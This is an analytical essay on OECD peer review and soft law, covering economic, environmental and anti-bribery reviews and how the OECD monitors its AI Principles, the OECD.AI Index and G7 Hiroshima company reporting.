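# OECD peer review and soft law as a basis for AI governance

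## How OECD peer review works and what it achieved, 1961 to 2021

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, based in Paris. It began work in 1961, replacing the body that had distributed Marshall Aid in Europe after the Second World War. Officials from its members meet in more than 200 committees and working groups to compare policies in almost every area of government. To influence governments, the OECD relies on comparable statistics, advice from its permanent staff (the Secretariat) and above all peer review, in which governments examine one another's policies and publish their conclusions. It cannot fine governments and has no loans to withhold from them. Researchers have studied the effects of peer review mostly in economic policy, environmental policy and the fight against bribery.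 The OECD has worked on these subjects for longer than on artificial intelligence, for which it adopted its AI Principles in 2019.

### Decisions and Recommendations

The OECD's founding Convention allows the organisation to take decisions, which bind its members, and to make recommendations, which do not. Both need the agreement of all members, but a member that abstains does not block the text, and the text does not apply to that member. According to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), governments that dislike a text usually abstain for this reason and seldom vote against it. Decisions are rare, and they bind a member only after it has completed its own constitutional procedures.

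A Recommendation does not legally oblige governments to carry it out. The OECD describes it as a political commitment that Adherents (the governments, members or not, that have signed up to it) are expected to do their best to put into practice. *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary* finds that member states have one limited legal duty, which is to examine whether the recommended measures are opportune. On that reading, a government that studies a Recommendation and then declines to act has met its legal duty. Texts of this kind, including the AI Principles, are soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding and carry no legal penalty. Treaties that states negotiate at the OECD do bind the states that join them, and one of these, the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, is the basis for the strictest peer review the organisation runs.

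*A New Form of Governance?* (Schäfer, 2004) concluded that governments choose voluntary procedures mainly to protect their own powers. It drew on 30 interviews with officials of the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Commission and national ministries. Governments that cannot agree on what to do about unemployment, for example, can still agree to monitor one another's efforts, which gives them an agreement without consequences they need to fear. If Schäfer is right, much soft law was not created primarily to solve the problem it addresses, and large effects would be somewhat surprising.

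### The six steps of a review

OECD Recommendations carry no penalty for governments that ignore them, so the OECD relies on governments to review one another. Pagani's OECD paper *Peer Review* (2002) describes the procedure as the systematic examination of one state's performance by other states, to help the reviewed state improve its policies and keep to agreed standards. Later researchers have adopted this definition. *Harder governance built on soft foundations* (Lehtonen, 2020) finds the same six steps in the OECD's Economic Surveys (from 1961), its Environmental Performance Reviews (from 1992) and the energy reviews of the International Energy Agency, a semi-autonomous body in the OECD family. A team carries out a desk study, visits the country and drafts a report. Other states then question the government in Paris, the OECD publishes the report and, in principle, someone follows it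 up.

Schäfer describes in detail how peer review works in the Economic Surveys. The review team consists of the Secretariat economists who cover the country. They send its government a long questionnaire about recent developments, forecasts and planned reforms, then visit to gather facts from ministries, the central bank, employers, unions and research institutes. They write a draft, return with it about three months later, press the government on the weak points they have found, and finish with a discussion among senior officials.

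In other programmes, the team also includes foreign officials, so a government might get its friends as examiners. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg tested this in *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?* (2022) for the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, where two donor countries examine a third. Across 516 reviews between 1962 and 2020, they found that a donor's strategic or ideological allies were no more likely than other countries to become its examiners. But donors under review had some influence over which recipient countries the examiners visited.

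Every member state sits on the Economic and Development Review Committee, which meets in Paris to examine draft Economic Surveys. Members receive the draft about four weeks before the meeting. A delegation of ten to fourteen people from the reviewed country opens by giving its view of the draft, pointing out mistakes and defending the country's policies. Two countries lead the questioning, the others follow, and the examination lasts between half a day and a day. The tone is diplomatic, though Schäfer's interviewees did not describe it as gentle.

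The government under review then tries to soften the most important part of the survey, an assessment with recommendations that runs to about twenty pages, sometimes negotiating phrase by phrase. The committee, not the Secretariat, publishes the survey and decides by unanimity, so the reviewed country must eventually accept the wording. Every other member must accept it too, which limits how far the criticism can be softened. The survey is then presented at a press conference.

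Follow-up varies by type of review. According to Lehtonen, Economic Surveys take place every 18 to 24 months and include a section on what happened to the previous recommendations. Environmental reviews are eight or nine years apart, though a country can choose to submit a progress report after five. Delegates have often complained about the gap between reviews, because many of the policymakers who heard the criticism have moved to other jobs by the time the reviewers return.

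### Transparency, pressure and learning

Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, distinguishes three ways peer review might change what a government does. One is transparency, since a review lets governments see what their peers are really doing. This matters most where no government wants to act alone. A country that prosecutes its exporters for paying bribes puts them at a disadvantage against exporters from countries that don't, so its government wants evidence that the others prosecute too.

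Peer pressure depends on that information. It is the influence that scrutiny, comparison and criticism by equals have on the party under review, and it affects both the officials in the room and the country's standing with its partners. Publishing the report can add public pressure if newspapers, campaigners or opposition politicians at home take it up. Less visibly, officials also learn from one another. They find out how another country drafted a law or ran an investigation, get to know which colleague to call, and may in time come to share the group's view of decent conduct.

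Which of these can help depends on why a government is falling short. A government that has weighed the drawbacks of complying and prefers not to will need pressure, whereas one that lacks trained staff or has misread its obligations will benefit more from teaching. In *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, Comley (2007) told a forum in Jakarta that pressure rarely works unless countries can be convinced that the policy is in their own national interest. He had taken part in the procedure as vice-chair of the committee that examines the Economic Surveys.

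### What governments did with the advice

Edwards (2013), in *Can economic surveillance make a difference?*, tried to measure how often governments adopt the OECD's recommendations. (Surveillance here means an international organisation's regular monitoring of countries' policies.) With a team of students at Seton Hall University, Edwards examined the 1,680 recommendations in the two most recent Economic Surveys for each of 24 countries. Two students coded each country separately and then settled their disagreements. Governments had adopted 52% of the recommendations, and another 28% were pending. Adoption ranged from 25% in Slovakia to 75% in Portugal.

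The 52% counts any official change in the spirit of the advice as "adopted", however small, so it includes both finished reforms and gestures, and the coding cannot separate them. Edwards concedes that it also does not show what governments would have done without the OECD. This is a serious gap because the reviewed government helps shape its own survey. Lehtonen reports that national officials sometimes ask for tougher recommendations on a topic so that they have a prestigious organisation's backing for policies they already prefer. The OECD may have helped such a recommendation become law, but it did not supply the idea.

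To get around this problem, Edwards studied countries in economic crisis. They adopted 60% of their recommendations, against 51% elsewhere. Greece's adoption rate rose from 46% before its crisis to 62% during it, and Hungary's rose from 59% to 73%. One would expect advice with no money behind it to fare worst in a crisis, because budget cuts hurt particular groups at once, while the benefits come later and are spread thinly.

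The problem is that Edwards counted a country as being in crisis if it was under an IMF programme. The IMF pays out its loans in instalments, which a government can lose if it fails to reform. OECD advice leans towards smaller deficits and lighter regulation, so a government cutting its deficit to keep an IMF loan would score as following the OECD. The extra nine points may therefore be due to the IMF's loan conditions. The group also has only six countries, and two of them, Iceland (43%) and Ireland (51%), did no better than the average outside it. The count still supports the modest finding that governments act, to some degree, on about half of what the OECD advises, though it doesn't show why.

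Lehtonen drew on documents, some fifty interviews and his own experience as a country delegate on the OECD's environmental review committee from 1996 to 2005. He reads the research as showing that reviews have had little direct effect on national policy. They have had some indirect influence by spreading shared ideas of good policy, putting topics on national agendas, and helping officials in disputes within their own bureaucracies. Pressure has worked best on laggards, who fear losing face in front of countries they regard as equals. He acknowledges that most of his evidence is old, and he uses the three programmes as illustrations rather than as a test. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, similarly concludes that critics who point to limited effects on policy may be overlooking important indirect ones, though these are the hardest to prove.

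An obvious remedy for a weak procedure is to make it stricter without turning it into law, for example through ranking, common criteria or more frequent reviews. Lehtonen calls this hardening, and his main point is that each form of it has drawbacks.

- If reviewers judge every country by the same indicators, they can compare and shame. When the OECD considered this for its environmental reviews, delegates from outside Europe feared that European policy would become the yardstick, and the Secretariat worried about a backlash. The reviews went on measuring countries mainly against their own objectives.
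- Blunter language gets more attention. A mostly northern group of countries asked for "punchy" recommendations, and southern European delegates resisted, since their governments might take offence.
- Frequent reviews keep up the pressure, but they also wear out the administrations that have to answer the questionnaires.
- A minister at the head of the delegation raises the profile of the meeting and can make the other delegates less frank.

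None of the three programmes was the hardest on every count. Reviewers tended to be more direct with small countries than with large ones. Lehtonen thinks the harder elements only work on top of softer ones, such as trust, habit and years of meeting the same people, and that a clumsy attempt at hardening can damage these softer elements.

Schäfer's comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the four procedures he examined, the European Union's two had stricter formal rules. One of them, the European Employment Strategy, had detailed guidelines, national action plans and more than a hundred indicators. The IMF was the most open, since it published its staff's report unchanged. The OECD had vaguer goals than the EU but the most thorough cross-examination, and its reports drew more attention. In August 2004 its survey of Germany was the second item on the country's main television news, while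 the EU's more precise employment recommendations hardly reached the newspapers. Despite this attention, the OECD's Economic Surveys had an extremely modest effect on national policy, according to a book-length study of European welfare states that Schäfer cites. His own interviews covered how the procedures work, and he did not measure their effects.

### The Working Group on Bribery

The OECD Working Group on Bribery is the best place to look for evidence that peer review can make governments do something burdensome. OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* dates the Group's founding to 1994 and quotes the campaign organisation Transparency International, which called its monitoring the "gold standard". The Group monitors compliance with the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires states to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. The United States had banned its own firms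 from paying such bribes in 1977, while many European countries tolerated them and even allowed tax benefits for them, so American governments lobbied for years to have foreign competitors held to similar rules. Because the Convention is a treaty, the Group can demand that states fulfil a legal duty. Bao and Hall, in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, trace the legal basis for the reviews themselves to Article 12, which requires the parties to run a programme of systematic follow-up.

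Jongen describes reviews that proceed in phases, each more demanding than the last. Phase 1 checks whether a country's laws meet the Convention. Phase 2 covers how the country applies them and includes a visit of about a week led by experts from two other countries. Phase 3 examines whether the authorities investigate and punish violations. Phase 4, which began in 2016, also covers enforcement, along with problems particular to the country. The country under review cannot block the report or its recommendations, so it has less control over the final text than a government has in an Economic Survey. It also cannot move to the next phase until it has dealt adequately with the recommendations from the previous one. If it performs poorly, the Group can make it repeat the evaluation more than once. Repeats tie up officials across several ministries for months, and one delegate called the prospect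 "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us".

When this fails, the Group can write to the minister, send a high-level mission, as it has done to Japan, Brazil and Sweden among others, or issue a critical press statement. Its most famous success was in the United Kingdom. The Group threatened to blacklist UK companies because British law fell short of the Convention, and Parliament then overhauled the law with the Bribery Act. But the Act also followed a bribery scandal in Britain, and Germany stepped up its enforcement after a scandal at the electronics company Siemens. One of Jongen's interviewees thought the best a delegate could do was hope for a large scandal. Peer review still deserves some credit in such cases, because the reviewers have already listed what needs fixing by the time a government wants to fix it.

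In 2015 Jongen surveyed 192 participants in the Group, nearly all of them state delegates, and 74 replied. Of those who answered the question, 76.1% thought the Group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and 51.4% thought the same of public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt under pressure themselves to carry out the recommendations their country had received. These are the impressions of people who work inside the procedure, most of those invited did not respond, and Jongen makes no causal claim.

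The enforcement record is much less flattering. By the time Jongen wrote, the Convention had 44 parties, and 21 of them had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International counted seven states as active enforcers in 2018 and four in 2020. Jongen's 17 interviews help explain why enforcement can be weak even when peer pressure is strong. Officials questioned in Paris often come from a justice ministry or a prosecution service and feel the pressure keenly, but their colleagues in the finance ministry do not. Prosecutors lack staff and money, and governments have other priorities. One delegate had informed the government of a negative report and "it hardly caused a stir". Another attributed the whole matter to political will.

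Counting cases may miss some of the benefit, since a company that fears prosecution might stop paying bribes. Jongen points to a survey experiment in Vietnam by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky, which found less bribery among multinationals from countries in the Convention than among those from other countries. The experiment covers one country, and it is evidence more for the treaty as a whole, including its criminal laws, than for the reviews.

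Later figures do not change this picture. OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026) describes enforcement across 46 parties up to the end of 2024 as "steady, but uneven". Belga News Agency, in *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*, reports that after its 2013 review Belgium, for example, changed its laws to give prosecutors more time to bring cases, widen the liability of companies and protect whistleblowers. Over the same period its courts convicted five individuals, and no company faced sanctions. A country that wants to join the OECD has a stronger motive to please the reviewers. Ukraine completed the legal procedure for joining the Convention in December 2026. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*, its foreign minister called this a milestone on the way to OECD membership.

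The Group has no authority over the firms that pay bribes. It examines states, which investigate and prosecute companies under their own criminal law. Even the threat against UK companies was a way to put pressure on the British government. Enforcement therefore depends on governments being willing to act. On 10 February 2025 the United States, which had done most to bring the Convention about, paused enforcement of its 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act by executive order. According to OECD (2025), the public record of the Working Group's meeting that March, the United States gave an oral update on the order, and other parties expressed concern about what it might mean for the Convention. The Group also discussed Denmark's late follow-up reports, heard an apology, and agreed to invite the Danish ambassador to its June session.

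Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, judged that the pause and staffing cuts had weakened American enforcement. Some enforcement continued, however. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) records a guilty plea that month from a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance firm, in a case the US Department of Justice had announced in 2013. Interpol and the Panamanian border police had arrested him in May.

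## The AI Principles and the Policy Observatory, 2019 to 2026

The Working Group on Bribery owes much of its strength to a treaty. The OECD has no treaty on artificial intelligence, only a Recommendation, and its governing Council has not asked governments to review one another's implementation of it. The OECD monitors them in other ways, mostly through its website, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory.

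### How governments agreed on the text

The OECD began working on AI in 2016. According to the official history accompanying the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its Digital Policy Committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and technical bodies, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's conclusions into a draft and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The process took a year, while the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

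*From What to How* (2019) lists the first Adherents as the 36 countries then in the OECD and six others: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes non-Adherents such as China, India and Russia, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text.

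The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023, and ministers revised the rest on 3 May 2024, mostly for reasons related to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The new version covers misinformation, misuse (deliberate or not) and uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Other changes concern environmental sustainability, the information that developers should disclose, and co-operation between jurisdictions, many of which were by then writing their own AI rules.

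### Who undertakes what

The first half of the AI Principles contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. AI should benefit people and the planet. Those who develop and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should be open enough about their systems that people know when they are dealing with one and can challenge a result that harms them. Systems should be robust, secure and safe in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The fifth principle is accountability, which includes tracking data and decisions and managing risk throughout a system's life.

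Nearly all of this comes with qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context" or "consistent with the state of the art". The qualifiers allow one text to cover both a hospital's scheduling software and the newest model from a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability). They also leave critics without a threshold for judging whether a company has complied.

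The second half of the Principles makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research and development, foster data and computing infrastructure for AI, shape a policy environment that encourages the use of trustworthy AI, train people and prepare for changes in work, and co-operate internationally. Much of this is industrial policy. A government can largely follow these recommendations by funding research, computing centres and training courses, without restraining any developer.

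Adherents make a political commitment to both halves. In a separate clause, the Council calls on all "AI actors", including companies, to put the five principles into practice according to their roles, but companies do not sign anything. The Council instructed the Digital Policy Committee to continue its work on AI, write practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging experience, and report on implementation. It did not ask the committee to examine individual companies or governments.

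The reporting duty is light. The original text required a report within five years. The revised text requires the next by 2029 and later ones at least every ten years. Even the OECD's environmental reviews are more frequent than that. The committee may report sooner, as it did in the first five years.

### The monitoring tools

The Observatory's database of national policies covers only one of the six steps of a peer review, publication, and part of another, the desk study. According to the five-year report to the Council (OECD, 2024), each of 70 jurisdictions has a national contact point, whom the OECD invites twice a year to fill in a structured survey of policies, with their budgets and target groups. The database, which the OECD runs jointly with the European Commission, held 1,020 initiatives in January 2024.

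The survey resembles the questionnaire at the start of an Economic Survey, but no economists visit afterwards to press the government on its answers. The answers are the final output, so a government that announces ten programmes and carries out two can still list all ten.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news reports of events in which AI systems caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards). In a submission to a United Nations advisory body, the OECD explains that the Monitor should reveal patterns in such events over time (OECD, 2024). It can also draw public attention to a company's product, which none of the other tools is designed to do. As a form of review, however, it involves little more than collecting and publishing reports. Nobody questions the company or its government, and nobody makes recommendations that could be checked later.

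The committee also approved two reports on how Adherents were implementing the Principles, in 2021 and 2023, the second subtitled "four years on". The later report updated the information on national strategies, looked at new regulatory frameworks and gave examples of what various governments had done. Each report involves a desk study, a draft and publication, and can follow up on the previous one. But the reports cover all Adherents together and rely largely on examples, so a government that has done little can go unmentioned. There are no country visits, and no delegation has to defend its record.

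National AI reviews, which the OECD carries out at a government's request, come closest to the older method of peer review. Germany and Egypt were the first. The German review, published in June 2024, drew on statistics and on interviews with public and private bodies. Its recommendations included building computing infrastructure and reserving a share of it for start-ups and smaller firms. The OECD also gives countries advice in other work. In October 2025 it found that Korean firms, especially small ones, lagged behind those in peer countries such as Germany in using AI, according to MLex's *OECD report advises South Korea to boost AI adoption, enhance training* (2025).

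Such studies include most of the steps of a peer review, but the OECD presents them as help with policymaking. It does not provide for examination by other governments or a fixed date for following up on the advice. Governments are reviewed only if they ask, so those with the most to hide can avoid review.

The questioning in Paris, which creates much of the pressure in a peer review, is therefore missing throughout. Government delegates do meet in the Working Party on AI Governance, which the committee created in 2022, and they comment on the Secretariat's drafts. OECD (2025), for example, is a working paper that they and a sub-group of the EU's AI Board discussed in June 2025, and it takes the delegates' feedback into account. But because the discussion is about a paper, a government can attend without having to explain its own conduct.

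The OECD had little to offer on enforcement in its submission to the United Nations. The UN body had listed enforcement among the functions that global AI governance might need. In reply, the OECD pointed to the Incidents Monitor and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, under which offices in 50 countries help settle complaints about companies' conduct out of court. The Guidelines cover the development and sale of technology, so a complaint could concern a frontier developer. The OECD added that these offices could still become better able to understand and resolve AI cases.

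### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, its first attempt to score countries on the AI Principles. The index covers only OECD members and has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. The technical paper, OECD (2026), describes a composite of 28 indicators. The OECD estimates missing values, puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. The scores depend partly on judgement, since different weights could change a country's position. According to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper, the OECD tested how sensitive the results were to such choices. It calculated scores for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between components.

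The Index is a form of hardening because it applies common criteria to every member, which delegates had resisted in the environmental reviews. The OECD took care to seek consent. An expert group met eight times in two years, and the Secretariat presented the method and results to the Working Party five times. The OECD describes the Index as "not intended as a country ranking" and advises caution in comparing one year with the next, since the indicators may change.

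Anyone can use the OECD's scores to rank countries, but the OECD does not endorse a ranking itself. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), by contrast, sorts 40 countries into three tiers and reports which have moved up or down. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the civil-society group CAIDP, also ranks countries.

The Index's choice of components matters more for the control of companies than its lack of a ranking. An earlier project page, OECD's *AI Index*, set out a plan to measure all ten principles in time for the 2024 review. The Index appeared almost two years after that review and covers only the five principles addressed to governments. It measures policies, institutions and national resources, and none of its five components covers whether developers are transparent, safe or accountable. Under the Index's design, a frontier developer could disregard all of the other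 five principles without lowering its home country's score. The OECD deals with company conduct separately, through the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire for organisations that develop advanced AI.

### A definition that reached binding law

The AI Principles have influenced law most clearly through their definition of an AI system. Under the OECD's November 2023 version, an AI system is machine-based, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and works out from its input how to produce results (content, for example, or a decision, prediction or recommendation) that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition adds that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The 2019 version referred to objectives defined by humans and did not mention content, so it fit chatbots poorly.

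The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights repeats both sentences almost word for word. Almost the only substantive change is that outputs "may" influence their environments, where the OECD has "can". The EU AI Act uses the same core but merges the two sentences, defining an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". This makes autonomy part of the legal test rather than a remark about how systems differ, so software with no autonomy falls outside the law. Adaptiveness remains optional because of the word "may". The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" comes from the OECD's 2019 text.

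Such extensive overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the Act's recitals list alignment with international organisations as an aim. But the influence ran in both directions. The OECD replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly to match other international processes. The European Commission listed "content" among the outputs of AI in its 2021 proposal for the Act, more than two years before the OECD did. EU governments also sit on the OECD's committees, so the Act was partly borrowing from text they had helped to shape.

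A shared definition helps companies that sell in several markets, because they can expect the same product to count as AI in each. But it determines only what the rules apply to. The EU's own legislators wrote the duties and fines in the AI Act, and a country could adopt the definition without imposing any duties.

### Did the Principles change national policy?

The OECD's five-year report concludes that Adherents are implementing the Recommendation and that it provides a "significant and useful" reference for their policymaking. In 2017 only a few countries had national AI strategies. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. The OECD compared these strategies with the Principles and found much in common, especially on research funding and skills. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies drew on the Principles, and the United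 Kingdom and Israel issued cross-sector principles that reflect the OECD's.

These statements are decent evidence that officials read the text and found it useful, but weak evidence that governments would have acted differently without it. *From What to How* counts the Recommendation as only the latest of more than 70 documents on AI ethics in three years, and finds its values "not new". A strategy that mentions fairness and transparency could have taken them from any of these documents. The recommendations to governments, such as supporting research and building skills, are also so broad that almost any AI strategy would match several of them.

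Countries outside the group of Adherents have also adopted AI strategies. Of the 1,020 initiatives in the database in January 2024, 170 came from the more than twenty jurisdictions that had not adhered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more than half of newly adopted national strategies came from developing countries entering the field for the first time, and most developing countries have never signed the Recommendation. A proper test of the Recommendation's effect would compare Adherents with similar non-Adherents before and after 2019, which the OECD's report does not attempt. The report acknowledges that few Adherents have mechanisms for evaluating their own strategies, so national evidence is often lacking too.

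Another weakness of the report, which Edwards also faced with the Economic Surveys, is that the governments being assessed supply much of the material. They were even more directly involved in this assessment, because a working party of their own delegates produced the report.

Policies have since diverged, which is a further reason for doubt. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) relays an early warning that culture, infrastructure and economic circumstances would lead countries to apply the Principles differently. The EU later passed a binding law with fines. In the United States, an Adherent since 2019, federal policy has shifted towards deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Both can cite the same recommendation that governments adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. Since the text is compatible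 with both courses, it probably did not determine either. The Principles plausibly gave governments a common vocabulary and a respectable starting point, which is roughly the indirect influence that Lehtonen found in older OECD reviews.

### The Global Partnership on AI and the absence of China

In 2018 France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI, which began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts with a secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 the two bodies merged their AI work under the GPAI name, in what the OECD calls an "integrated partnership". The merger ended some duplication and gave countries outside the OECD, notably India, a seat alongside its members, but it did not add a procedure for examining any of them. The Index does not yet cover the partnership's members outside the OECD, though the OECD intends to include them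 when it has comparable data.

China is not a member of the OECD or GPAI, and the OECD did not list it among the Adherents in 2024. It could adhere, since the Council invites all non-members to do so, and as a G20 member it has already welcomed principles taken from the same text. But it does not take part in the Working Party, where other governments could ask how it applies the principles, and the OECD.AI Index does not score it. *Policy and Governance* notes that the development of advanced models remains concentrated in a few countries. China is one of them, so even a full peer review among Adherents would leave out the government with authority over some of the world's leading developers.

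## Company reporting under the G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

Since February 2025 the OECD has collected reports from companies as well as governments. Through the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, it publishes the companies' answers to questions about how they manage the risks of advanced AI. It does this for the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). OECD peer review depends on governments that take turns as examiners and find it hard to leave the organisation to avoid a bad report. Companies do not examine one another and can stop reporting at any time.

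### From the Code of Conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, their digital ministers adopted a package of texts that included the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by two Washington policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

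The Code is voluntary and consists of 11 actions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists them in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Developers should identify and reduce risks before release, deal with vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk policies, and secure their systems against intruders and insiders. They should also label AI-generated content where technically feasible, invest in safety research, support technical standards, protect personal data and intellectual property, and give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education. None of the actions specifies a level of risk at which a developer should withhold a model, so companies that follow the Code set their own limits.

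At first nobody monitored whether companies followed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that after a ministerial declaration in Trento in March 2024, the G7, then under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring organisations that chose to apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the G7 governments and outside experts, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September. The final version opened on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

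Several of the companies that the G7 wanted to monitor helped write the reporting questions. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributing organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Each company also writes its report alone, whereas a government must agree the wording of its Economic Survey with the other OECD members.

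### The two versions

The first questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes: identifying risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Nearly all the answers were free text of any length. Some of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are probing, such as whether outside experts help to assess risks and how a company guards its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Others, such as those about projects that support the UN's development goals, let companies promote themselves. Each company confirms that its answers are accurate when it submits the form.

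The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The seven themes stayed the same. The main change is that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes it possible to count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD hoped that the simpler format would attract small and medium-sized firms.

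### Who reported

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. It published the first 19 in April, and the last arrived in late December. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones.

By the launch of version 2.0, 57 organisations had promised to use it, according to Japan's ministry. The OECD's list of pledges, published a day later, has 56 entries. By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list of reports showed 35 on the new version. Of these, 31 were submitted between June and September, and four were published in November. Only 21 of the 56 pledgers had reported, based on a comparison of the two lists. This count includes Google, although its name is missing from the text of both lists. The pledge list has a gap where Google would appear alphabetically, and an unnamed American company reported in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 that company was Google. The 35 pledgers without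 a new report included Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. The other 14 reports came from organisations not on the pledge list, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

Some organizations that pledged to report may still do so. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but has extended the deadline to 15 January 2027.

| Company | Helped to draft the framework | Reported in 2025 | Pledged to use version 2.0 | Reported on version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
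|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes (apparently) | Yes (apparently) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

Five of these nine companies reported in 2025 and five in 2026, with Cohere replacing Amazon. The growth in participation therefore came almost entirely from organisations that are not frontier developers. The new participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. They can explain how they use AI, but they do not decide how the most capable models are trained and tested.

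Meta and xAI could report if they wished. Organisations are eligible to report if they are based in an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another Adherent to the AI Principles. This excludes companies based in China, such as DeepSeek.

Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out. Eight came from Japan, where the process began. No organisation listed under Italy or the United Kingdom has reported in either round. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that encouragement from a company's own government matters a good deal.

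Getting organisations to report again has also been difficult. Of the 25 that reported in 2025, 16 had done so again by the end of November. The other nine had not reported for more than a year, though their old reports were still on the public list. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. Those that miss the deadline may lose their place under the "HAIP Brand", a page with the names and logos of participants.

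### What the reports contain

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises their findings. Larger technology firms described more advanced evaluations and concentrated more on systemic risks. Organisations that develop highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but use of watermarks and similar tools was limited. Engagement with civil society was less developed than with governments and universities.

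These findings describe what companies wrote. When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it went further and said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the reports cannot establish it because the OECD had not checked them against the companies' conduct.

Bogen and colleagues took a more critical view of the 24 reports available by late November 2025. They also received 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, developers and civil-society representatives. The survey improved on the earlier studies by including people outside the companies that had chosen to report. But researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the results do not represent the companies that did not report.

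The reports were hard to compare because they differed in scope and length. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists 60 pages for Microsoft's report, 30 for OpenAI's, 14 for that of Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and 10 for Anthropic's. Length is a poor measure of candour because a short report may link to long documents that the company has already published, and about a third of the reports made heavy use of links. A company can change a linked page at any time, which makes it harder to hold the company to what it reported the year before.

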